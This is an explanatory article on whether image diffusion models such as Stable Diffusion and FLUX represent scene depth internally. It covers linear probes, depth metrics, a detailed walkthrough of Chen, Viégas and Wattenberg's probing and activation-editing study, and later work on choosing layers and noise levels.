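# Testing whether image generators represent scene depth internally

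## Image generators, depth maps and probes

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a written description. It learns from flat grids of coloured pixels, yet in the pictures it produces, streets narrow toward a vanishing point, distant cars are smaller than near ones, and objects hide what is behind them. While producing a picture, the network may compute how far each part of the scene is from the viewer, or it may only have learned patterns in flat pictures, without representing distance.

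To test whether an image generator represents depth, researchers record the numbers the network computes internally and check whether a very simple formula can turn them into distances. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg ran this test on Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023).

### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Most large image generators today are diffusion models, which are networks trained only to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it until a picture remains.

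Doing this on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced it by working on compressed pictures. They first train an autoencoder, which in most systems is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. In an example from the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers at each, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. According to *EagleDepth* (2026), the recent generator FLUX.2 also shrinks height and width eightfold but keeps 32 numbers per position. Nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents, according to another textbook,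 *Generative Models* (2026).

For each training example, the software encodes a picture, picks a noise level at random, mixes in that much noise and has the network predict the noise. Training drives down this quantity:

average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy latent, t the timestep (which fixes the noise level), y the caption, and ε_θ the network's guess at the noise. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading systems now use a variant called flow matching. *Chameleon* (2026) gives the formula for FLUX.1, an earlier model in the FLUX series, as Z_t = tZ_0 + (1 − t)Z_1, where Z_0 is the clean latent and Z_1 is pure noise. At t = 0.25 the mixture is a quarter picture and three quarters noise. The network predicts the difference Z_0 − Z_1, which is the direction from the noise to the picture.

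To make a new picture, the system starts with a latent of pure noise. At each denoising step, the network estimates what to remove, and the system removes part of it. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) takes 20 steps by default, and a faster version takes four. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Every step runs the whole network again, so each produces a new set of internal numbers.

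The network is a stack of layers. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, whose layers shrink the grid in stages and then enlarge it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and processes them as a sequence, updating each patch with information from all the others. In both designs, each layer outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the image. These vectors are called the layer's activations, or features. In one version of FLUX.2, each vector has 3,072 entries.

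A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors. Rombach and colleagues feed these vectors to the image generator through cross-attention, in which every image position takes in information from the words. Many newer models instead join the text vectors and the image patches into one sequence.

This training procedure includes no measurements of distance. Each training example is a picture with a caption, and the loss compares predicted noise with actual noise. For their controlled experiments, Zeng and colleagues used 168 million images with one machine-written caption each. Lens was trained on 800 million pairs, with captions averaging about 109 words. A caption that long may well describe a lamp in front of a sofa, which suggests which object is nearer, but it doesn't give the depth of any pixel. Some generators are exceptions, such as version 2 of Stable Diffusion,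 which incorporated depth as a prior. Chen and colleagues avoided it and used version 1. If a generator trained without depth data does represent depth in its activations, the most likely reason is that information about a scene's layout helps it predict the noise.

### Metric, relative and inverse depth

Depth, in this field, is the distance from the camera to whatever surface shows at a pixel, and a depth map is an image that gives this distance for every pixel. Suppose a room contains a lamp one metre from the camera, a chair at two metres and a wall at four. Researchers may write down the same room in several ways:

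| | Lamp | Chair | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric depth, in metres | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative depth, scale unknown | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Inverse depth, one divided by metres | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Relative inverse depth, scale and shift unknown | 13 | 8 | 5.5 |

Relative depth with an unknown scale preserves the ratios between distances but not their absolute size, so depths of 5, 10 and 20 could describe either a room or a dollhouse. Inverse depth, which many papers call disparity, gives near points large values and distant points values close to zero, so the far horizon cannot dominate an average.

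The last row is inverse depth multiplied by ten, plus three. A reader who has only that row and doesn't know those two numbers can still tell that the lamp is nearest and the wall farthest, but not how many times farther away the wall is. Subtracting 3 from each value makes the wall four times as far away as the lamp, while subtracting 0.5 makes it only two and a half times as far.

A monocular depth estimator is a network that predicts a depth map from a single image. The task has no unique answer. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, note that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image, though most of them are physically implausible. An estimator therefore has to rely on cues such as perspective, the usual sizes of objects, their position in the image and atmospheric haze. Some images remain ambiguous,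 such as one that could show either a castle or a printed photograph of the same castle, an example given by Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*.

Depth estimators differ in which row of the table they deliver. MiDaS, introduced in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues, 2019), gives inverse depth up to an unknown scale and shift. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a current system from Apple that aims to give depth in metres. The system takes a picture or a video clip and predicts inverse depth normalized by the focal length of the lens. To convert this to metric depth, it needs the focal length, which comes either from the data the camera stored with the file or from a second, smaller network that estimates it. A generated picture wasn't taken with a camera, so only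 the network's estimate is available.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* that if researchers instead retrain the whole network on depth, a good result does not show whether the network already represented depth or its weights were merely a good starting point for learning it.

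The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

prediction = W · a + b

Here a is the activation vector at one image position, W is a list of weights, one for each entry of a, and b is a constant. The probe uses the same W and b at every position in every picture. If the grid of activations is coarser than the picture, researchers enlarge the resulting map by interpolation.

Take a layer with only two numbers per position. At the lamp they are (2, 2), at the chair (1, 1) and at the wall (3, 1). Training might settle on W = (1, −2) and b = 3:

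- lamp: 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 metre
- chair: 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 metres
- wall: 3 − 2 + 3 = 4 metres

The probe finds a combination of the two numbers that gives the depth, since neither gives it alone. Going by the first number, the chair would wrongly be nearest, and the second does not distinguish the chair from the wall.

However, this success provides no evidence, because the probe has three numbers to adjust and only three points to fit. It could have matched almost any distances, including random ones. With 3,072 entries per position, a probe has 3,073 numbers to adjust, so the risk of such a fit is greater. Researchers therefore score a probe on pictures it was not trained on.

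Restricting the probe to a weighted sum keeps it from doing much depth estimation itself, but a network might store depth in a form that no weighted sum can recover. El Banani and colleagues see no reason to require that geometry be encoded linearly, and they use a larger probe that combines several layers.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose a probe predicts distances of 1.2, 2 and 3 metres in a new room where the true distances are again 1, 2 and 4 metres. Four common scores for these predictions are as follows.

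| Score | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Square the errors, average them, take the root | √((0.04 + 0 + 1) / 3) = 0.59 m |
| Absolute relative error (AbsRel) | Divide each error, sign ignored, by the true depth, then average | (0.2 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.15 |
| Share within a factor of 1.25 (δ₁) | Divide the larger of prediction and truth by the smaller; count the pixels where the result is under 1.25 | Ratios 1.2, 1 and 1.33: two of three, 67% |
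| R-squared (R²) | One minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean | 1 − 1.04 / 4.67 = 0.78 |

The wall accounts for nearly all of the RMSE because errors are squared, so its one-metre error counts 25 times as much as the lamp's 20-centimetre error. The two errors count almost equally in AbsRel, which divides each error by the true distance, because the lamp is only one metre away. The factor-of-1.25 share doesn't depend on how far an error exceeds that factor. If the probe had put the wall at 40 metres, the share would still be 67%. R² compares the probe with always guessing the average depth, which scores 0. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

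RMSE is in the same units as the labels. If the labels are relative inverse depth, an RMSE of 0.5 does not mean an error of half a metre, and it cannot be compared with an RMSE from a test that used different labels.

Some tests replace distances with yes-or-no questions, such as whether one region is farther away than another. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case. If the probe gives two "yes" cases 0.9 and 0.4 and two "no" cases 0.6 and 0.2, the "yes" case has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) uses the AUC because it does not depend on the threshold chosen to separate "yes" from "no".

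Relative predictions need one more step before AbsRel or the 1.25 share is meaningful. *OpenDepth* (2026) describes a least-squares fit that finds the scale a and shift b that bring a·p + b as close as possible to 1/d, where p is the raw prediction and d is the true depth. The predicted depth is then 1/(a·p + b). For the values 13, 8 and 5.5 from the first table, the fit gives a = 0.1 and b = −0.3, so the predicted depths are exactly 1, 2 and 4 metres and the error is zero.

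This alignment uses the true depths of the test picture, so the resulting score doesn't measure whether the predictor got the scale right. The error it hides can be large. When Eigen and colleagues corrected only the average log depth of each picture in an older system's predictions, the system's logarithmic RMSE fell from 0.41 to 0.33. Wu and colleagues found that people who inspect depth maps notice the stretching and shifting that alignment removes. They warn that scores with the same name may use different alignments, which would make them not comparable.

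### What a depth test can ask

A generator's probe score is easier to interpret alongside scores from other networks, so researchers often run the same probe on models that weren't built to generate images. DINOv2 learns from pictures without labels or captions, largely by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. El Banani and colleagues got accurate, detailed depth maps from both DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, so generators are not the only models from which a probe can recover depth. The maps from CLIP and MAE were blurry and seemed to follow rough rules such as "floor pixels are close".

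Three questions are easy to run together here.

Depth is readable if a stated kind of probe can recover it from the activations on new pictures. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) defines "3D awareness" the same way, as the extent to which one can recover a scene's structure from frozen features.

A probe may find depth in a layer because the network computed it or because the layer passed it on from the input. Pictures contain many two-dimensional cues that correlate with distance, and *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), which studies view direction, notes that probing alone has difficulty separating a three-dimensional variable from such cues. A layer cannot add information about a given picture, but it can rearrange the information in the input so that a weighted sum is enough to read depth. A test of whether the network does this has to apply the same probe to the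 input, whether pixels or VAE latent, and measure how much worse it performs there.

A probe can read depth from a network's activations even if the depth is a by-product that no later layer uses to make the picture. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) repeats the standard caution that successful decoding does not establish use. To test for use, researchers have to alter the activations in the middle of generation so that the probe reads a different depth, let the remaining steps run, and check whether the layout of the finished picture has changed to match.

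## A complete test, step by step: depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2023 study is a good example because it covers the whole procedure. The researchers generated pictures, labelled them, trained probes, ran comparisons, and then edited the activations to see whether the pictures changed. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now several generations old.

### Pictures and labels

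Chen and colleagues first generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each. Every picture had its own starting noise and its own prompt, taken from LAION-Aesthetics v2, the collection of captioned images that Stable Diffusion's developers had used to fine-tune it. Using generated pictures let the researchers record the activations at every step, but a generated scene has no true distances to measure.

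They therefore ran MiDaS on each finished picture and used the resulting map of relative inverse depth as the label. A second network, TRACER, marked the objects most likely to draw a viewer's attention, producing a mask that separated foreground from background. The researchers wanted this mask because many of Stable Diffusion's pictures look like photographs of a sharp subject against a blurred background, so the model might represent only foreground and background and not a continuous range of distances.

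Then they discarded 383 of the 1,000 pictures. They removed pictures with explicit sexual or violent content, visibly corrupted ones (about 10% of the set), ones without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and ones in which TRACER found no foreground object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to train the probes and the other 371 to test them.

Dropping the corrupted pictures was reasonable, because MiDaS was trained on natural images and its labels for a garbled scene would be unreliable. But if Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to represent a scene's depth coherently, that failure would most likely appear in the corrupted pictures. The results therefore apply only to pictures that look like coherent scenes with a clear subject.

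### The probes

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion has 16 self-attention layers, in which every image position takes in information from all the others. Chen and colleagues trained one depth probe and one foreground-mask probe for each layer at each of the 15 steps, for a total of 240 of each. They kept the training time, optimization method and learning rate the same for all of them.

The researchers had first compared self-attention layers with convolutional layers, where each output depends on a neighbourhood of only 3 by 3 positions. Probes generally did worse on the convolutional layers, improving only where the U-Net had shrunk the grid to 8 by 8, so that a small neighbourhood covered much of the picture. The researchers attribute this to depth requiring information from the whole image.

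Each depth probe has this form:

predicted depth map = Interp(W · a)

This is the weighted sum from the lamp example without the constant b. Interp enlarges the result to 512 by 512 pixels, the size of the picture. The layers range from 64 by 64 positions, with 320 numbers at each position, to 8 by 8 positions, with 1,280 numbers at each.

For a layer with 16 by 16 positions, the 246 training pictures provide 62,976 vectors to fit 1,280 weights. The risk of overfitting is much lower than in the lamp, chair and wall example, where three numbers were fitted to three points. However, neighbouring positions in a picture are similar, so the vectors provide less information than the same number of independent examples.

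Training minimized the Huber loss, which treats small and large errors differently. For an error e and a threshold δ:

- if |e| is at most δ, the loss is e² / 2
- if |e| is larger, the loss is δ(|e| − δ/2)

With a threshold of 1, an error of 0.4 adds 0.08 to the loss, which is half its square. An error of 3 adds 2.5, while half its square would be 4.5. A few badly wrong pixels, perhaps along the edge of an object, therefore influence the weights less than they would under a squared loss.

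The researchers also tried adding a penalty for abrupt changes in predicted depth, because depth usually varies smoothly from pixel to pixel. The penalty made the predictions worse in all six layers for which they report the comparison. In a 16 by 16 grid, each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and depth often jumps between blocks that large.

For the foreground mask, the probe computes two weighted sums at each position, one for foreground and one for background, and assigns the position to the class with the larger sum. The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for masks with no overlap to 1 for identical masks. If the true mask has 100 pixels, the predicted mask has 120, and 90 pixels are in both, the Dice coefficient is 180 / 220, or 0.82.

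### Scores and comparisons

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on a copy of the U-Net with random weights and on a self-attention layer of the VAE.

| Activations | Step | Foreground mask (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained U-Net | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained U-Net | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
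| U-Net with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The step-15 scores for the trained U-Net are averages over the self-attention layers in its second half, where the grid grows again. At that step, the RMSE was 0.474 in the best of the six layers that the researchers list separately and 0.594 in the middle of the U-Net, where the grid is only 8 by 8. Part of that difference may come from the coarse grid rather than from what the layer represents, because 64 values cannot reproduce the outline of a chair, however accurate each one is.

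The network with random weights shows how well a probe of this size can do when the generator has learned nothing. The gap in depth error between the two networks is large, even though the comparison if anything favours the random network, since its scores come from its best layer while the trained network's are averages.

The random network's Dice score of 0.30 is less useful as a baseline than it looks, because a trivial rule could score higher. In a later part of the study, the researchers moved each foreground mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and the moved masks still had a median Dice of 0.46 with the originals. A square object would have to cover about 40% of the picture to overlap that much with its moved copy, and marking every pixel of that picture as foreground would score 0.58. The random network probably scored only 0.30 because its probe had little useful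 information and marked most pixels as background. The trained network's 0.85 is well above both scores, but its advantage over a trivial rule is smaller than the table suggests.

The comparison with a random network also doesn't show how much the probe gains from location alone. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* reports that activations in Stable Diffusion models contain a learned positional embedding, a signal that depends on location in the picture. The bottom of a picture often shows nearby ground and the top shows distant background, so a probe could reduce its error by using this signal, which a network with random weights has not learned. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that their probes memorized where objects tend to be, because the pictures include people, vehicles, furniture, animals and machinery. They don't report how accurate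 it would be to predict the same average depth map for every picture, which would have measured the effect directly.

The VAE comparison tests whether depth was already easy to read in the latent before the U-Net processed it. At step 15, when the latent is clean, the VAE's activations give a fairly good foreground mask but a poor depth map. At step 5, they give almost nothing. So the U-Net seems to convert the information in the latent into a form from which a weighted sum can recover depth. This is the study's best evidence that the U-Net computes depth, but the researchers tested only one layer of the VAE, and the U-Net also receives the prompt, which the VAE does not. A prompt that mentions a hotel room suggests a likely layout, though it doesn't determine where the bed goes.

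### What an RMSE of 0.47 means

The meaning of this score depends on how the researchers scaled the MiDaS maps. Neither the paper nor the README of their released code, which Ecosyste.ms' *scene-representation-diffusion-model* (2023) reprints, describes the scaling. A probe that finds nothing useful will do best by predicting roughly the average depth everywhere, and its RMSE will then be close to the standard deviation of the labels. The probes on the random network and on the VAE at step 5 scored 0.95 and 0.96, so the labels probably have a standard deviation of about 1, though this is not confirmed.

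If so, the variance of the labels is also 1, and the conversion is simple:

R² = 1 − 0.47² / 1 = 1 − 0.22 = 0.78

The probe would then account for about 78% of the variation in the MiDaS maps at step 15 and 72% at step 5. At step 15, the VAE would account for 29% and the random network for 10%. These values are slightly too high, because squaring the average of several errors gives a smaller number than averaging their squares.

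In *From Pixels to Pictures*, a student project at the University of California San Diego, Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues repeated the probing on 617 pictures from the same version of Stable Diffusion, again with MiDaS and TRACER labels. The matching number of pictures suggests that they reused the original set. If so, the project tests the procedure but not the choice of pictures. Their foreground probe also scored a Dice of 0.85. For depth, they measured the linear correlation between prediction and label, which is 0.74 in their table but 0.84 in their text. Squaring a linear correlation gives the R² that the prediction would get after the best possible rescaling, so these figures correspond to R² values of 0.55 and 0.71, both below the original 0.78. The students used a single layer and their own training settings, which may explain the difference, but their results give no reason to think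 that 0.78 is too low.

Even an R² of 0.78 doesn't show that the probe recovers a continuous range of distances. The labels are inverse depth, so near objects take up most of the range of values. Suppose a person one metre away, with an inverse depth of 1, fills 40% of a picture, and the inverse depths of the background are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.2 (20 metres to five). A prediction with one value for the person and another for the whole background would get an R² above 0.99, without any information about which parts of the background are farther away.

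The filtering adds to this concern, because every picture in the set has a foreground object. Kulkarni and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.71, which compares only the order of the pixels from near to far, but a perfect foreground mask alone would score about 0.85 in the example. However, Chen and colleagues show depth maps from their probes that match the labels for both indoor and outdoor scenes, which suggests that the probes recover more than a mask. Measuring how much more would require scoring the background separately.

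### Depth in the early steps

The scores rose steeply over the first five steps and hardly changed after that. At step 5 the picture still looks mostly like noise to a human viewer. In Chen and colleagues' example of a hotel room, the probe already shows the layout at this step, but MiDaS failed until step 11 when run on pictures decoded from the partly denoised latents. The foreground probe outlined the main object even earlier, at step 2, while TRACER could not find it in the noisy picture. Kulkarni and colleagues saw a similar gap, with depth appearing in the probe's output by step 3 and in MiDaS's by step 10.

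This comparison is unfair to MiDaS. Chen and colleagues trained a new probe for every step, so the step-5 probe learned from 246 pictures at exactly that noise level, while MiDaS learned only from ordinary images. Its failure at step 5 shows that MiDaS handles heavy noise badly, but a depth estimator trained on noisy pictures might do much better.

The VAE probe is a better comparison, since it uses activations computed from the same noisy latents. Its RMSE at step 5 was 0.96, against 0.53 for the U-Net probe. If the researchers trained it separately at each step, as they did the others, then training on noisy inputs cannot explain the difference. But a weighted sum of one VAE layer's activations is a weak baseline, and a larger network trained on the noisy latents could probably recover more depth information.

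Another possible comparison would run MiDaS on the generator's own estimate of the finished image. At each step, the network's estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the finished latent, which decodes to a picture that is blurry but has little noise. This would show whether the probe finds the layout earlier than an ordinary depth estimator can.

There is no depth map of the half-finished picture at step 5, so the probe learns to predict the MiDaS map of the finished one. With the sampling method used here, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the final picture. In that sense the depth information is present before the first step, but no weighted sum could extract it. The result shows that after about five steps the U-Net has made much of it extractable this way.

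The editing experiments separately support the claim that the layout settles early. When the researchers edited the foreground activations only in later steps, they could not effectively move the objects.

### Editing the depth map

To test whether the generator uses the depth information, Chen and colleagues changed the activations during generation and kept the prompt, the starting noise and the network's weights the same.

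They first took the MiDaS map of a finished picture and moved it by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, filling the empty strip at the border with the values at the map's edge. The moved map was the target for the new picture. Then they generated the picture again, pausing the network at every self-attention layer in each of the first three steps. At each pause, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the moved map, then let the network continue from the adjusted values. The remaining 12 steps ran without edits.

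The adjustment uses the gradient of the probe's error, which gives the direction in which to change each activation. The probe from the lamp example had weights (1, −2) and a constant of 3, and it read the lamp's activations (2, 2) as a distance of 1 metre. To make it read 2 metres, plain gradient descent moves the activations along the direction of the weights, from (2, 2) to (2.2, 1.6):

2.2 − 2 × 1.6 + 3 = 2 metres

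The researchers used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately. The probe's weights stay fixed, so only changes to the activations can reduce the error.

They made five different moves for each of the 371 test pictures, which gave 1,855 edited pictures. They then ran MiDaS on each one and compared the result with the requested map. The median RMSE was 0.63 for the edited pictures and 1.02 for the unedited pictures, measured against the same requested maps.

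If both maps have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation r between them follows from RMSE² = 2(1 − r). On that assumption, the edits raised the typical correlation with the requested map from about 0.48 to about 0.80. The remaining error could arise even if the generator responded fully to the edits, because the probes that guided them were imprecise. The probes' RMSE was still 0.53 at step 5, and it was higher in the earlier steps, when the edits were made. Some of the requested maps may also have been impossible to match with a natural-looking scene because of how the researchers filled in the border.

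Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the foreground masks, this time editing only the layers in the second half of the U-Net during the first five steps. The median Dice score between the requested mask and TRACER's mask of the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the edit. By repeating such edits with small shifts, they produced a sequence of pictures in which a motorbike moves across the scene.

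These results show that editing the activations changes the layout roughly as requested. They are weaker evidence that the generator uses distance itself, because moving a depth map sideways also moves the outline of every object in it. A generator that represented only foreground and background could respond to the edit by moving the object, and the MiDaS map of the new picture would then match the requested one fairly well.

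A smaller experiment comes closer to testing distance. The researchers copied an object's shape within the depth map, then made the copy more and more distant. A second object appeared at the corresponding place in the generated picture, and it looked farther away as its requested depth increased. In some examples it also became blurred, as a distant object would in a photograph focused on the foreground. In one it became smaller, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had shrunk the copy's outline in the requested map to match the perspective. They had to prepare each map by hand, so they report only examples and no overall score.

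Chen and colleagues concluded that Stable Diffusion contains a linear representation of scene geometry, although it learned only from flat images, and that their edits support a causal link between this representation and the finished picture. They contrast their probe, which needed only a weighted sum to recover depth, with the small neural networks that Kim and colleagues had independently used on another diffusion model.

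This conclusion is limited because the experiment used MiDaS both to label the probes' training data and to score the edits that the probes guided. Suppose MiDaS tends to estimate blurred regions as distant. The probes would learn to detect activations associated with blur, the edits would add blur, and MiDaS would estimate that the region was farther away even if the objects in it had not moved. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since objects visibly change position in the example pictures. But the 0.63 figure measures agreement with MiDaS, including any consistent errors it makes. Scoring the edited pictures with an unrelated depth estimator, or asking people which of two objects looks nearer, would show how much of the improvement remains.

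## Choosing the images, the layer and the denoising step

Chen and colleagues had to rely on MiDaS for their labels because generated scenes have no true depth. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the generator on photographs or rendered scenes with known depth, but they would then be testing how it represents images it is given rather than images it creates. They also have to decide which layer to read and at what noise level. If they try many settings and report the best, the search can raise the score.

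### Generated, photographed and rendered scenes

Only generated pictures show what the network represents while it composes a scene, but photographs can come with measured depth. NYUv2, a widely used set of indoor photographs, includes a sensor's distance readings for each picture. To test the network on a photograph, researchers add noise to it and have the network estimate that noise, as it did in training. The layout of the room is already in the input, partly hidden, whereas generation starts with only noise and a prompt. A good score on photographs shows that the network can extract depth from a scene it receives. It probably does something similar for scenes it invents, since it uses the same weights, but the photographs don't test this.

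Studies that use real footage don't always use measured labels either. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* probed video generators on real videos but took its labels from VGGT, a network that reconstructs a scene from several views. The researchers considered VGGT's output, computed from all the frames, much more accurate than the labels supplied with the videos.

Graphics software renders a picture from a three-dimensional model, so the exact distance at every pixel is available. Researchers can also move a chair back by a metre and change nothing else. But rendered pictures look different from most of the generator's training data, so a low score may only be due to the unfamiliar style.

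Some researchers train on one source of images and test on another. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) trained a depth decoder on photographs, then applied it to the activations of FLUX.1-dev while it generated 200 new pictures. This could show directly whether a result from photographs carries over to generation, but the scores can't settle it because the two error measures conflict. Absolute relative error was higher on generated pictures than on photographs (1.359 against 0.118), while RMSE was lower (0.229 against 0.370). This is probably because the labels differ. The photographs had depths in metres, while the generated pictures had labels from Depth Anything v2, an estimator that normally gives relative inverse depth. Those labels are near zero for distant points, and dividing by them produces very large relative errors.

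### Adding noise to a photograph

To read activations for a photograph, researchers first encode it into a latent z₀. They then choose a timestep t, draw random noise ε, and mix the two:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Finally, they run the network once on z_t and t and record the activations of the chosen layer. They don't need the network's output.

The number α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. If α_t is 0.64, the latent gets a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. A latent entry of 1.5 with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. Stable Diffusion has 1,000 timesteps, and its standard noise schedule gives these weights:

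| Timestep | α_t | Weight of the latent | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Papers number the denoising steps in opposite directions, so their findings are easy to misread. Chen and colleagues counted from pure noise, so their step 1 is the noisiest. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, "early" timesteps have little noise. Akarken and colleagues report that early timesteps carry coarse layout in FLUX.1 but fine detail in the video generator Wan 2.1, and describe this as the same trend. They presumably numbered the steps in opposite directions for the two models.

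The network also requires a prompt. A caption can contain clues about the layout, so a probe might score well partly because of the words. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* and the video study use an empty prompt, which rules this out. Akarken and colleagues instead had a language model caption each photograph. They also passed the words "near" and "far" through the network and, for each word, gave their decoder a map of how well each image position matched it.

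*DiFuse* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt "Generate the depth map of this image" to get activations that would help a model answer spatial questions. The prompt is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes the activations unsuitable as evidence about ordinary generation, because the network has begun to draw a depth map.

An empty prompt has its own drawback, which probably depends on the noise level. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how internal features influence one another in FLUX.1 and found that the prompt drives much of the computation at first, but the image becomes the main influence as denoising proceeds. The network can therefore probably do without a prompt when there is little noise. When there is a lot of noise, an empty prompt removes information the network normally uses, so a low probe score may reflect only the missing prompt.

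Because the noise is random, the same photograph gives different activations each time. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* averages the activations from eight noise samples per photograph. If the random parts are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The probe then gets a cleaner signal than any single pass contains, so its score may overstate how well the network itself can read depth, since the network has only one pass at each step.

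### Layers and noise levels in U-Nets and video generators

*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* again has the most systematic search on photographs. The researchers divided Stable Diffusion's U-Net into four encoder and four decoder layers, and tested seven properties of a scene. They number the decoder layers from the output inward, so the signal passes through D4 first and D1 last. D3 was best for every property. They suggest that D4 has only begun decoding and that D1 is too close to the noise the network has to output.

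The best timestep differed much more between properties. It was 20 for telling whether two regions have the same material, 60 for telling which is farther away, 160 for matching objects with their shadows, and 360 for telling whether two regions lie on the same plane. A timestep that suits one property can therefore be poor for another. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), probes that identified plankton species did best at about timestep 25.

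Even for depth, the best timestep depends on the test. *CleanDIFT* (2024) reports that linear probes predicting whole depth maps did best at timestep 299, and that low timesteps gave inaccurate depth. The noise has a weight of 0.64 at timestep 299, against 0.24 at timestep 60. The two results may not conflict, because deciding which of two regions is farther away is much easier than predicting a depth map, and the Stable Diffusion probe did it almost perfectly. When scores are that close to the maximum, many timesteps may do nearly as well as the best one.

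Adding noise destroys information about the scene, but it can still help because the network also receives the timestep, which indicates the noise level and changes what the network computes. When there is little noise, the network can estimate it from local detail, but when there is more, it has to rely on the overall layout. *CleanDIFT* partly separates the two effects by training a copy of the network to reproduce the original's activations for different timesteps from a clean image. With these noise-free activations, the best timestep for depth rose from 299 to 499. This fits the idea that the network's high-noise computations are good for depth but limited by the noise in the input, although the copy only imitates the original's activations.

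The video study found a similar middle range. For each generator, the researchers compared three layers at four timesteps and measured how accurately a probe could reconstruct the positions of visible points. The probe was most accurate when it used layers in the middle of the network and a low, but not the lowest, noise level. The researchers reason that early layers have not yet formed high-level features and that late layers specialize in producing the colours of each frame. The pattern held for every video generator they tested, but they tried only twelve combinations for each, so the best setting is known only roughly.

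These results all come from footage or photographs with added noise. During generation, layout appears while the picture is still mostly noise, as Chen and colleagues found. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025), which trains decoders to produce previews from a generator's activations, also reports that coarse geometry appears early and that later steps refine it. So the noise level at which a probe predicts depth most accurately may differ from the one at which the layout forms.

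### Diffusion transformers

For the transformers that have largely replaced U-Nets, the evidence is less direct. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, which process text and image with separate weights, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which process them together. Akarken and colleagues compared several ways of reading depth from it on NYUv2:

| Activations given to the decoder | AbsRel (lower is better) | Within a factor of 1.25 |
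|---|---|---|
| Double-stream, no noise | 0.622 | 74% |
| Single-stream, no noise | 0.478 | 78% |
| Single-stream, no noise, with "near" and "far" maps | 0.431 | 82% |
| Single-stream, four noise levels, with "near" and "far" maps | 0.118 | 95% |

They attribute the large improvement in the last row to combining noise levels, which they think carry different information. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) reports a similar benefit for image classification from averaging the predictions made at five noise levels.

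But the comparison in *MMDiff* doesn't isolate the effect of combining noise levels. The single-level rows all use a clean latent, where *CleanDIFT* suggests depth predictions would be poor, so one moderately noisy level might have produced much of the improvement alone. The decoder is also far larger than a linear probe. And a probe that combines noise levels tests what can be recovered from several separate passes, while a generator partway through denoising has not yet run the later ones.

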